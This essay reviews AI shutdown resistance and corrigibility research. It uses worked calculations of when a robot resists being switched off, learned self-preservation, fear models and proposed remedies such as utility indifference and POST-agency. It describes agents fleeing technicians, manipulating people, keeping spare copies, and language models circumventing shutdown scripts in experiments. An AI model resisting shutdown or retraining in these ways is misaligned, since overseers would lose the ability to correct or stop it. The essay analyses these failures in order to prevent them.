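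Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalizes this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, including survival, because those means are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom adds that a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect one running copy, but it still has a reason to protect its goals. It might therefore accept shutdown but resist retraining.

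Hinton's battle robot would have a built-in survival drive if its designers gave it the goal of not being destroyed. Omohundro uses "drive" differently, to mean an instrumental tendency that an agent acts on unless something contradicts it. Bostrom dislikes that usage because it suggests a felt urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most do so for good instrumental reasons.

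An agent can also learn to value its continuation as an end in itself, even if nobody designed it to. It would then behave much like an agent with a built-in drive, but its developers might not know it had one.

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines the difference mathematically. An agent that values survival for itself chooses its policy to maximize the expected value of

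Σ γ^*t* · alive(*t*)

where alive(*t*) is 1 while the agent is running and 0 afterwards, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. An agent with only instrumental self-preservation maximizes the expected value of Σ γ^*t* · *r*(*t*), where *r*(*t*) is its reward at time *t*. Altman argues that the two can behave identically in most environments, so watching an agent avoid shutdown may not show which kind it is.

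The clearest exception comes after a task is finished. In the 2019 exchange, Yann LeCun answered Russell that "once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears". A robot with a survival drive would still have a reason to resist shutdown at that point. But this test works only for tasks that end, which excludes jobs such as keeping a building clean.

| Self-preservation | Where it comes from | After the task is finished | What would remove it |
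|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | The agent's goal | Disappears | Completing or changing the goal |
| Learned as an end | Flawed training | Remains | Retraining, if anyone notices |
| Built-in survival drive | The designer | Remains | Leaving it out |

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out at least four conditions that a corrigible agent must meet:

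1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

These conditions require much more than a working switch. A robot that stands still while the technician presses the switch fails the third condition if it detected last week that the switch was broken and didn't report it. A program that shuts down on request fails the fourth if it has left another program running elsewhere that won't shut down. A fear of shutdown works against all four conditions because it gives the machine a reason to move away, plead or lie, leave a broken switch alone, and keep a spare copy of itself.

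Soares and colleagues say it is easy to make a weak program stop at the press of a button. Difficulties begin when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or talking people out of pressing it.

### The case against a survival drive

The argument against building in a survival drive has five premises:

1. People will sometimes need to stop or change a machine that is pursuing its goals competently.
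2. A machine with goals may already have an instrumental reason to prevent this.
3. A survival drive strengthens that reason, and remains when the task gives no reason at all.
4. A capable machine will often have some way of acting on the reason.
5. Designers can get the benefits of a survival drive by other means.

Designers should therefore leave it out.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers are less likely to specify goals perfectly on the first try as those goals become more complex, and people need to be able to stop a machine that pursues the wrong goal effectively.

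A small calculation illustrates the second and third premises. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will switch off a robot before it finishes work worth 10 to it. The robot can always prevent the shutdown by walking out of reach, but this would use time and energy worth 4. If it stays put, its expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. This is less than 4, so the robot complies.

Now suppose the designer adds a survival value of 5. Shutdown would cost the robot 15, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. This is more than 4, and the robot walks away, although neither the work nor the technician has changed. In general, such a robot resists when

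*p* × (*T* + *S*) > *C*

where *p* is the chance of shutdown, *T* is the value of the remaining task, *S* is the value of survival and *C* is the cost of interfering. The table keeps *C* at 4.

| Situation | *p* | *T* | *S* | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 3 | Complies |
| Ordinary task, survival drive | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | Resists |
| Important task | 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 6 | Resists |
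| Task finished, shutdown certain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Task finished, shutdown certain, survival drive | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Resists |

Leaving out a self-preservation drive isn't enough to make a robot corrigible, because a robot with an important task can still have a reason to resist shutdown until the task is finished. After that, however, only the drive would give it a reason to resist.

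Soares and colleagues prove a general version. Let *c* be the value an agent receives for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the agent can give up some value to make the press less likely, it will do so whenever *c* is below some threshold. In the example, complying is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3*c* and interfering is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the threshold is about −3.3. Adding a survival value of 5 has the same effect on the robot's choice as setting *c* to −5, which is below the threshold. They also prove that an agent will try to cause its own shutdown if *c* is too high. It might misbehave so that people press the button. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by offering a large reward for shutting down.

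A designer might instead keep the survival drive and penalize interference. In the second row of the table, a penalty of 1 would be enough because it would raise the loss from interfering to 5. But if shutdown became certain, the expected loss from shutdown would rise to 15, and the penalty would have to exceed 11. The robot would also have a reason to look for interference the penalty didn't cover, such as persuading the technician to go home. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

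Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system that prefers to continue will not necessarily resist interruption, because it also needs a policy and available actions that can affect the interruption. A robot arm bolted to the floor could have a survival drive but do little to stop someone from using a switch on the far wall. The argument is therefore weak for simple machines but becomes stronger as machines become more capable, because they lose less by interfering. If the robot with the ordinary task lost only 2 by walking away, it would resist even without the drive.

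The fifth premise has the least direct evidence. A robot can avoid falls without valuing its own continuation, the AI in Salib and Goldstein's model responds to deterrence without a survival drive, and Yoshida and Man had to write concern for others into their agents directly. But a survival drive might still have some benefit that these cases don't show. Researchers could test this by building two robots that differ only in whether they have the drive, then measuring how well each works and how readily it shuts down.

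### How training can turn a means into an end

A machine may acquire a drive for self-preservation even if its designers leave it out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how an agent can learn to value something that people wanted only as a step towards something else.

In one example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. Developers often train agents by having people choose between recordings of behaviour and then inferring a reward function from the choices. The usual method assumes that people choose the recording that contains the most reward. If they choose partly for what will happen later, the inferred function will reward the agent for the means as well as the end.

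This sounds harmless, since an agent rewarded for useful steps might simply take them sooner. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous, using a world with three states:

- a waiting state, with a reward of 0
- a stepping stone, with a reward of −1
- the goal, with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the waiting state

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1% chance of success. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting, and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function mistakenly gives the stepping stone +1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full cycle earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while standing on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible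 result.

A smaller mistake wouldn't necessarily help. Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake as the share β of the learned reward that comes from a state's future value instead of its immediate reward. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the agent gets stuck if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. Something similar has happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

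Staying on could become a goal in itself in the same way. Suppose people compare recordings of a delivery robot and prefer the ones in which it ends up charged and running, because it can then deliver more parcels. The learned reward function might give the robot reward just for being on. Like the stepping stone, being on is useful, easy to maintain, and worth little by itself. The robot might then sit on its charger and avoid technicians even when it had no parcels to deliver. This example extends the mechanism beyond the theorem, which covers only the three-state world.

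Marklund and colleagues give an example in which a person's goal is for the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful, so the learned reward function assigns them reward, and the agent stays on to keep taking them. Strictly speaking, the agent values the steps and stays on to collect the reward, although Marklund and colleagues describe this as self-preservation for its own sake. They argue that this could happen but do not prove it.

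Evolution may have done something similar to animals. Marklund and colleagues note that biologists often explain the desire for food or play as a means to reproduction that became an end in itself. Fisher suggests in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that the fear of dying was useful because it kept people alive long enough to raise children. If so, a designer who copies that fear into a robot gives it a fear that evolved to help people raise children, which robots don't do.

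### How a fear model could come to fear the off switch

A learned danger signal might lead a robot to avoid shutdown even if its reward function were correct. This is an inference from how fear models work, not an experimental finding. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) provides the nearest support. It represents shutdown as a state that an agent can't leave, and notes that the "death" state in an earlier model fits the same definition. A learner that knows only that its run ended can't tell shutdown from death.

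Suppose a designer trains a robot with something like Lipton and colleagues' method, in which a fear model learns from the moments before each catastrophe:

1. Some training runs end because the robot falls down the stairs, and others end because a technician switches it off.
2. The software records every run that ends early as a catastrophe.
3. The last few moments of each run go into the danger buffer. Some show the edge of a staircase, and others show a hand reaching for the switch.
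4. The fear model learns that both predict danger.
5. When a technician later approaches, the predicted danger lowers the value of standing still.

If the fear model gives an approaching hand a danger score of 0.8 and the fear factor is 5, standing still carries a penalty of 4. A robot that could step away for a penalty of 1 would do so, even though it has no survival drive and might have no work left to do.

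This could happen only if technicians shut the robot down during training, the software labeled those shutdowns as accidents, and the robot was able to avoid or block the approaching hand. Changing the label is the easiest fix. Engineers could also run the fear model on recordings of ordinary shutdowns before the robot goes into use and check that the fear scores are low. Neither step would rule out fear of things that resemble past dangers. If the robot had learned from real accidents to fear people carrying tools, it might fear the technician as well.

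The harm from a false alarm depends on what the fear makes the machine do. SAGE, a driving system, hands over control when its fear is high, so if it mistook a technician for a threat, it would put someone else in charge, which is roughly what the technician wanted. A robot with a retreat drive that made the same mistake would move its off switch out of the technician's reach.

Designers can also make the opposite mistake and build an agent that seeks shutdown. Gunter and colleagues describe an agent that receives negative rewards everywhere except in the shutdown state, where the reward is zero, so it shuts itself down as soon as it can. Sanchez and colleagues' agent similarly ended its episodes early when it received constant penalties. A robot that was always a little afraid might do the same.

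### How often do goals lead to resistance?

LeCun's main reply to Russell was that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be stupid enough to give it a goal without safeguards. Russell answered that developers set wrong objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media software that selects content to maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier. He added that people can modify a machine's goals far more easily than a child's or a company's, but this is true only as long as the machine does not resist the change.

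LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". His evidence was that orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate others. This is weak evidence about machines. In the calculation above, a point of task value and a point of survival value have the same effect. But if LeCun is right, a built-in survival drive would be more dangerous than an instrumental one, which is a good reason not to build it.

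A survival drive makes an existing problem worse if Russell is right, and creates one that would otherwise hardly exist if LeCun is right. The case against the drive therefore doesn't depend on which of them is right. Neither argued for building one, but Hinton expects people to do it.

The researcher Alex Turner complained on his blog, TurnTrout, that the participants never discussed the right question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is optimal or that an agent learns to seek it. Several researchers have tried to answer this mathematically, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

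Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions, if the agent can't leave the shutdown state and maximizes its long-run average reward. *SurvAIval* cites this result to explain why the incentive to avoid shutdown comes from an agent's objective and not from a survival instinct. An agent that shuts down can end up in only one state, while an agent that stays on can choose among many. If there are ten possible final states, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the best, staying on is optimal nine times out of ten. But "most" here refers to all possible reward functions, and developers don't choose theirs at random.

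Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to apply this to trained agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that they assume training determines what an agent does in familiar situations but leaves every possible assignment of rewards in new ones equally likely. If a learned reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely function that favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

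Elliott Thornley studied an agent that can prevent the pressing of its shutdown button, cause it, or leave the button alone. He makes six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory. The most important one here is that the agent's preferences depend only on what follows, not on whether it tampered with the button. He proves that such an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. In the earlier calculation, this means that interference has no penalty, so any expected loss from shutdown is enough to make the agent interfere. Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch for the same reason.

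Two other results give a less one-sided picture. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even with randomly selected desires, a rational agent is biased towards leaving less to chance and preserving its desires. The bias towards preserving desires supports Bostrom's worry about retraining more directly than his worry about shutdown. Gunter and colleagues prove that an agent's willingness to shut down can survive small changes in its environment. If every nearly optimal policy shuts down within *N* steps on average, then in a similar enough environment, policies even closer to optimal will shut down within *N* + 1 steps on average. The exception is "playing dead", when the new environment contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, such as a robot turning off its lights while it keeps running.

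### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad asks whether any of these arguments shows that an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down, and concludes that each needs substantial further assumptions.

Thorstad objects to instrumental convergence because an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes. Even if avoiding shutdown helps with one goal, it may not help with the whole set. A catastrophe would also obstruct many of the goals an agent might have. Thorstad is also unconvinced by Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training leaves an agent's behavior in new situations completely open. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Thorstad considers the existing shutdown tests too limited to support conclusions about catastrophes.

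Against Thornley, Thorstad points out that people usually ask an agent to shut down before they press the shutdown button. The agent may comply even if it wants to continue, just as a dog may drop something disgusting on command even if it wants to eat it. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason not to defy the request.

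This seems right about the theorems. They show that resistance would be optimal for many possible goals under certain conditions, not that developers are likely to train an agent that resists. But Thorstad's alternative depends on how much weight the agent gives to people's wishes. In the calculation, defying a request might increase the points lost by interfering from 4 to 7. A robot with 5 points of work left would then comply even if shutdown were certain to follow the request. If it also valued its survival at 5 points, it would lose 10 by complying, so it would resist. Thorstad gives designers some reason to think that a machine without a survival drive might be easy to shut down, but adding a survival drive undermines that reason.

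The critique also covers only catastrophes. Thorstad says critics are unlikely to deny that some AI systems already resist shutdown in some situations, and adds that resistance isn't always undesirable. A robot that avoids a technician trying to shut it down can be a problem for its owner without being a threat to humanity.

Thorstad also complains that avoiding shutdown resistance can greatly reduce how much an agent achieves. One approach is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this on agents that collect coins in a small grid, where pressing a button prolongs the game. The ideal agent collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, but is equally likely to choose a short game or a long one. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100,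 this agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would press the button and collect 100. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, because the long game could offer any number of coins.

Many machines may lose less usefulness than this suggests by having no preference about how long they run. A delivery robot's owner can decide that for it, so the robot loses little. But the robot needs to recharge, and if a flat battery counted as the end of a run, it might have no preference between recharging and stopping in the road. Whether the loss is acceptable therefore depends on which decisions about its own running time the machine has to make.

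### Can fear be limited to physical damage?

Supporters of engineered fear can reply that designers should make the robot fear broken legs but not the off switch. Fisher argues for something similar. A robot with no self-protection would suffer avoidable damage from collisions, heat and electricity, and would never go for repairs. It doesn't also need to fear death, because a robot confident that someone will restart it has little reason to fear being off.

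Fisher's own formula, however, protects the wrong part of the machine. It adds up the harm an action would do to people's health, society's well-being and the AI's mind, each with its own weight. Fisher values the mind highly and the body only modestly, since a backup can move to a new body. But retraining changes a machine's mind and deletion destroys it, so a machine that protects its mind has a reason to resist the corrections people may most need to make. Protecting its legs and battery instead would be safer. Fisher also doubts that any limits on self-protection would hold, because a software error could disable them or the AI could reason its way around them.

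A robot that fears only hardware damage does pass the easy test, and lets a technician switch it off on level ground.

Now suppose the switch has failed, and the technician has to open the casing with a screwdriver and pull out the battery while the robot is still on. The robot detects a sharp tool near its wiring, a panel coming loose and a falling voltage. It would detect the same things if a vandal were taking it apart. If it estimates a 60% chance of damage with a loss of 10, the expected loss is 6. That is more than the loss of 4 from walking away, so the robot leaves. The technician can't turn it off, even though it has no survival drive or fear of shutdown. It also fails Soares and colleagues' third condition, because it avoids someone who may have come to repair its switch.

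Better recognition would help. If the technician wore a badge the robot could verify, its estimate might fall to 10% and its expected loss to 1, and it would stay. But the badge might be hidden under a raincoat, or the camera might be broken. Faults like these are more likely when something has gone wrong with the robot, which is also when people most need to stop it.

Recognition does not help when the damage is real. Suppose the robot has trapped someone's hand and a firefighter cuts its power cable, ruining electronics worth 10. The robot correctly predicts the damage, and if damage is all it fears, it has a good reason to pull away. The owner would gladly pay for new electronics, but the robot's fear does not account for that.

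The designer could tell the robot to ignore any damage done by an authorized person, but the robot would still have to identify that person correctly. Restricting what the fear can do would be simpler. The robot could still back away from ice, dogs and staircases, but it would hold still for anyone who opened its casing or cut its power, so its owner would have to accept the risk of vandals wrecking it.

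## Designs that allow retreat without resistance to shutdown

Suppose a fire starts in the corridor while a delivery robot is on the third floor of a block of flats. The robot should leave, because the fire would destroy it. On the stairs, a firefighter presses its off switch so that a moving forty-kilogram machine doesn't knock over the people behind it. The robot should then stop, even though the fire is getting closer.

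Designing a robot to retreat from danger without resisting shutdown is hard even if it fears only fire. If someone shuts it down while it is escaping a fire, it will probably burn, so its fear of fire gives it the same reason to resist as a fear of shutdown would. Researchers have proposed several ways to make machines accept shutdown, but they have mostly not considered machines that are fleeing something.

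### Orders before self-protection

The simplest rule ranks human orders absolutely above self-protection. Asimov's laws put the two in the same order, but his robot Speedy got stuck because its self-protection had a weight that could cancel out an order. Under an absolute ranking, the robot first finds the options that obey people, then considers its own safety only to choose among them. Mathematicians call such values non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lower value adds up to the higher one.

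*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which a robot can block its off switch, trigger it or leave it alone. The robot passes if, whenever a person wants it off, blocking the switch is always worse than some other option. A robot on the stairs of a burning building passes if it ranks obeying shutdown absolutely above protecting itself. It runs from the fire while it has no orders, and stops when a firefighter presses the switch.

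The weakness is that the ranking covers only orders that reach the robot, so a robot could flee into a basement with no radio signal without disobeying anyone. The designer could give staying reachable the same absolute priority, but then the robot wouldn't accept the slightest loss of contact for the sake of anything else. If its radio worked 99.9% of the time in the burning corridor and 99.8% on the stairs, it would stay in the corridor. A sensible version would require only a minimum level of contact, which someone would have to set.

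Language models provide some evidence on how well a stated priority works. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models could get around a shutdown script to finish maths problems. Grok 4, a model from 2025, got around the script 67% of the time despite instructions to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced this to 2%, which is still a high failure rate for an off switch. A language model has only a learned tendency to follow such a rule, while a robot's designer can put the rule in fixed code that training doesn't change.

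### Compensation for being switched off

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues analysed, removes the robot's reason to care whether anyone presses the switch. It pays the robot, in utility, exactly what a shutdown would cost it. Let *U*(run) measure how well things go by the robot's ordinary goals, and *U*(off) how well they go by the goal of shutting down properly. The robot maximizes

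- *U*(run), if nobody presses the switch
- *U*(off) + θ, if somebody does

where the compensation is

θ = E[*U*(run), given no press] − E[*U*(off), given a press]

and E stands for the expected value. Suppose finishing the delivery is worth 10 and being off is worth 0. Then θ is 10, and the robot expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the switch. Walking out of reach would cost it 4 and gain it nothing, so it stays.

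On the stairs, if being off now means burning and the robot values that at −20, the compensation θ must rise to 30. If a designer had fixed θ at 10 after tests on level pavement, the robot would get −10 for stopping and 6 for getting away, so it would run. The robot therefore has to recalculate θ as its situation changes and include everything it fears in the calculation.

Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such agents act as if certain that nobody will ever switch them off. They have no reason to keep the switch working, and they will start long projects even when they are very likely to be shut down before the projects produce results. Thornley adds that the proposal specifies what the agent should value but not how to train it to do so.

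The compensation also gives the robot a reason to "manage the news", as Soares and colleagues put it. Suppose a day's work is worth 20 in dry weather and 0 in icy weather, and each is equally likely. A robot that doesn't influence the switch averages 10 a day. But if it can arrange for somebody to press the switch whenever there is ice, the days without a press are all dry, and θ rises to 20. The robot then gets 20 every day without doing any extra work, but someone has to switch it off on every icy day.

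In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility, which addresses a different problem, that of what a robot learns from interruptions during training. Suppose a garden gate leads to a delivery worth 10, and a technician stops the robot at the gate half the time. A learning method called SARSA values the gate by what actually happens next, so its estimate falls to about 5. The robot then prefers a back route worth 6 and has thus learned to avoid the technician. Q-learning values the gate by the best action available there, whatever the robot ends up doing, so its estimate stays at 10 and the robot keeps using the gate. Orseau and Armstrong also modified SARSA so that it ignores interruptions.

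Gunter and colleagues explain that these methods treat an interruption as part of the agent's behavior rather than as an event in its environment. The methods also assume that the interruption forces a particular action and doesn't end the run. Adding a fear model can undo safe interruptibility. Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear is built on Q-learning, but if the software labels interruptions as catastrophes, the robot learns from the fear penalty to avoid the technician.

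### Uncertainty about what people want

"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot whose goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences but which is uncertain what they are. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. If the owner switches it off, the robot treats this as evidence that acting would have been a mistake.

For example, the robot is considering a short cut through a neighbour's garden. It estimates a 70% chance that its owner would approve, worth 10, and a 30% chance that its owner would object, worth −10. Acting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the owner allows the good short cut and stops the bad one. Waiting is worth the most, so the robot has a reason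 not to disable its off switch.

But owners make mistakes. If *q* is the chance that the robot is wrong to act and *e* is the chance that the owner decides wrongly, then waiting is worth 10 × (*q* − *e*) more than acting. The robot waits only if it estimates that the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Suppose the owner is wrong 5% of the time. A robot with a 30% chance of being wrong will wait, but if training reduces this to 2%, it will act without asking. The robot therefore stops deferring once it is confident enough, whether or not that confidence is justified.

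Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds two conditions: people must be able to judge whether an AI should be off, and they must act on that judgement, which is hard when the AI is making them money.

Fear makes the robot less willing to wait. Suppose being switched off also lowers its payoff by *S*, because it has a survival drive or because the fire is behind it. If the owner never makes mistakes, the robot still waits as long as *S* is below 10, but the limit falls to about 2.6 if the owner is wrong 20% of the time. *S* could easily exceed that for a frightened robot on the stairs. Fear also narrows attention to the danger, which could make it harder for the robot to stop and consider what the firefighter might know.

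This design is more useful for quiet decisions than for emergencies. The driving system SAGE gets much of the same benefit by handing over control when its fear passes a fixed threshold, which doesn't depend on the car's estimate of its expert's reliability.

### No preference about how long to run

Utility indifference depends on an exact tie between stopping and continuing, so making either slightly better breaks the tie. Thornley's proposal, POST-agency, is to train agents that still have no preference between the two after such a change. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the agent sees and does before it shuts down.

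Thornley compares this to ice cream. A person may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If pistachio and mint were exactly tied, adding the chips would make the person prefer the mint, so the lack of preference isn't a tie. A POST-agent treats run lengths like flavours. It prefers the better of two runs of the same length, but nothing makes it prefer one length to another.

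The next case involves risky outcomes instead of sure ones. Suppose a robot will deliver two parcels if a technician switches it off at noon and five if it runs until evening. Hiding from the technician takes time, so the robot delivers one fewer parcel, but hiding raises its chance of running until evening from 10% to 90%.

| | Off at noon | Runs until evening | Average number of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
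| Carry on working | 2 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Hide from the technician | 1 | 4 | 3.7 |

An ordinary agent hides, because hiding has the higher average. Thornley shows that, given some further conditions that competent agents plausibly meet, a POST-agent ignores how likely each length is and compares the options within each column. Carrying on is better in both columns, so it doesn't hide. It acts like a person who is certain they can't change when they will die.

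Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way. Each agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. The reward for a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where λ is a number below 1, *i* is the number of the current game, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has played eight long games earns only 0.66 times the basic reward for a ninth, but 1.52 times for a short one. Since it can't remember what it chose, the best it can do is choose at random, and then collect as much as possible.

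On new games, agents trained with the common PPO algorithm scored 0.75 for randomness, where 1 is perfect, while agents with ordinary rewards scored 0. They also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, compared with 67% for the ordinary agents. The coin percentage doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing a short game, which is Thorstad's complaint. Thornley expects this loss to be smaller in practice because, outside such games, almost every option leaves some chance of stopping at any time. The agent therefore need not choose a length at random, and will still give up $1 today for $3 tomorrow.

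A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested whether the training carries over to language models that can influence their own shutdown. In the test questions, doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score for every run length, as hiding does in the table. Training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. It was the most likely answer to more than half of the questions before training and to almost none afterwards. But Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so raised the score for every run length, so it may have learned to leave shutdown alone instead of the intended rule, which would be safe enough. However, these were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a 30% chance of interfering is far too high for a machine in use.

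A POST-agent can run from fires. In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road now, with a 50% chance that a car will disable it, or wait one step for a gap. It expects its shutdown signal at step five either way. Crossing earns 4 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't, or 2 on average, while waiting earns 3. The robot waits, because only receiving a specific signal counts as shutdown, and it can still try to avoid anything else that might disable it, such as a car. On the burning stairs, a POST-agent would get as far from the fire as it could, but wouldn't spend effort stopping the firefighter from reaching the switch.

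That definition has a drawback that Thornley's example doesn't show. If the switch is broken and a technician opens the casing to pull out the battery, no signal arrives, so the robot would treat the technician as it treats the car. A designer would have to define shutdown to include every way that authorised people might stop the robot, including crude ones.

POST-agents can also be reckless, because they ignore how their actions affect the chance of shutdown. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely. The agent steals, although this reduces the expected total from about $100 to $3. Thornley replies that the agent won't resist shutdown, so people can switch it off and retrain it to dislike stealing. But the threat of shutdown will never deter it, so a robot fleeing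 a fire would need a separate reason not to push people aside.

### Shutdown as the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. People control the switch and press it in exchange for useful work. An AI that became dangerously capable could reach the switch by itself and would turn itself off.

Conitzer develops this idea into a safety valve. The AI's main goal is to shut down. If it can't, its secondary goal is to do its job. It works inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, the inner one is deliberately weak, and the off switch is in the space between them. Any ability that would worry people should provide a way out of the inner sandbox. For example, visiting a certain website could open the inner sandbox, so an AI that gained free access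 to the internet would use that access to shut down.

The main danger with an AI that wants to be shut down is that it will provoke its own shutdown. Suppose a robot can earn shutdown by working for eight hours, or get it in one minute by knocking over a visitor. If it prefers to be shut down sooner, it will knock over the visitor. Its owner could refuse to switch off a misbehaving robot, to avoid rewarding it, but would then give up the main use of an off switch. Soares and colleagues raised the related worry that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, which Goldstein and Robinson argue they can overcome. Even if they are right, an owner would still need some way to stop a violent robot without giving it what it wants.

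Conitzer lists other ways the plan could go wrong. The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. It might delay shutting down to finish its secondary task, especially if it had been trained to complete every objective. Operators might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, until the valve no longer opened in time. People might also come to depend on the AI, which might one day work out how to leave.

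How a shutdown-seeking robot behaves in a fire depends on what counts as shutdown. If burning counts, the robot should walk into the flames. If only the switch counts, the robot will run from the fire to reach its switch, but it has a reason to survive only until somebody presses it. An owner who wants the robot back in one piece needs it to avoid fire for some other reason.

This proposal has little experimental support so far. It also faces the problem Marklund and colleagues warn about, that agents may stay on to collect rewards for steps towards shutdown.

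### Indifference to existing

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that the right target is a system that places no value on its own continuation. Mao takes the idea from accounts of suicidal states of mind, keeping features such as a lack of concern for the future and leaving out the suffering. Formally, *s* and *s*′ are two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running, *U* is the agent's utility and *G* is how well its goal is going. The agent is existentially indifferent if

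*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′)

for every such pair. Existing is then worth exactly what it contributes to the goal.

This rules out a survival drive but not instrumental self-preservation. A robot whose unfinished delivery is worth 10 still loses 10 by being off, and it satisfies the equation. Mao accepts that such a system may keep itself running when this serves its goal, and proposes a further constraint that would stop it from considering its own existence when it plans. But the robot then couldn't work out that being destroyed in a fire would prevent the delivery. The constraint would therefore remove much of its reason to run from the fire, as well as its reason to resist shutdown by the firefighter.

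The evidence concerns writing style. Mao scored 600 texts by six language models for signs of indifference to ending, then trained a model on 500 artificial examples, which moved all five scores in the expected direction. Mao says the study doesn't test how the models respond to shutdown. Mao also raises the possibility that a model could learn to sound indifferent while still preferring to continue, which a score based on wording would reward.

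### Adding a fear of fire

The table compares how much each design reduces the system's usefulness, how further training might affect the design, and what happens when a designer adds a fear of fire.

| Design | Cost in usefulness | Further training | Adding a fear of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders before self-protection | Low, if "reachable enough" will do | Holds in fixed code, may weaken in a learned rule | Works, because any order outranks the fear |
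| Compensation for shutdown | Low, but plans as if shutdown never comes | New values require new compensation | Works only if the compensation covers the fear |
| Uncertainty about people's wishes | Time spent waiting | Weakens as confidence grows | Reduces willingness to wait |
| No preference about run length | Won't pay for more time, and can be reckless | Simple rule, but durability untested | Works for fire, but may extend to a cut power cable |
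| Shutdown as the goal | Work depends on access to the switch | More skill may mean less work | Mostly serves to reach the switch |
| Indifference to existing | Unknown | May become a performance | Conflicts with the ban on considering its own existence |

Further training is the least studied of the three. Gunter and colleagues proved that willingness to shut down survives small changes, and their proof can apply to an agent that keeps improving at the same task. But it assumes that the agent's rewards stay almost the same, and a strong new fear changes them. A machine that passed every shutdown test therefore needs testing again after its designer adds a retreat drive.

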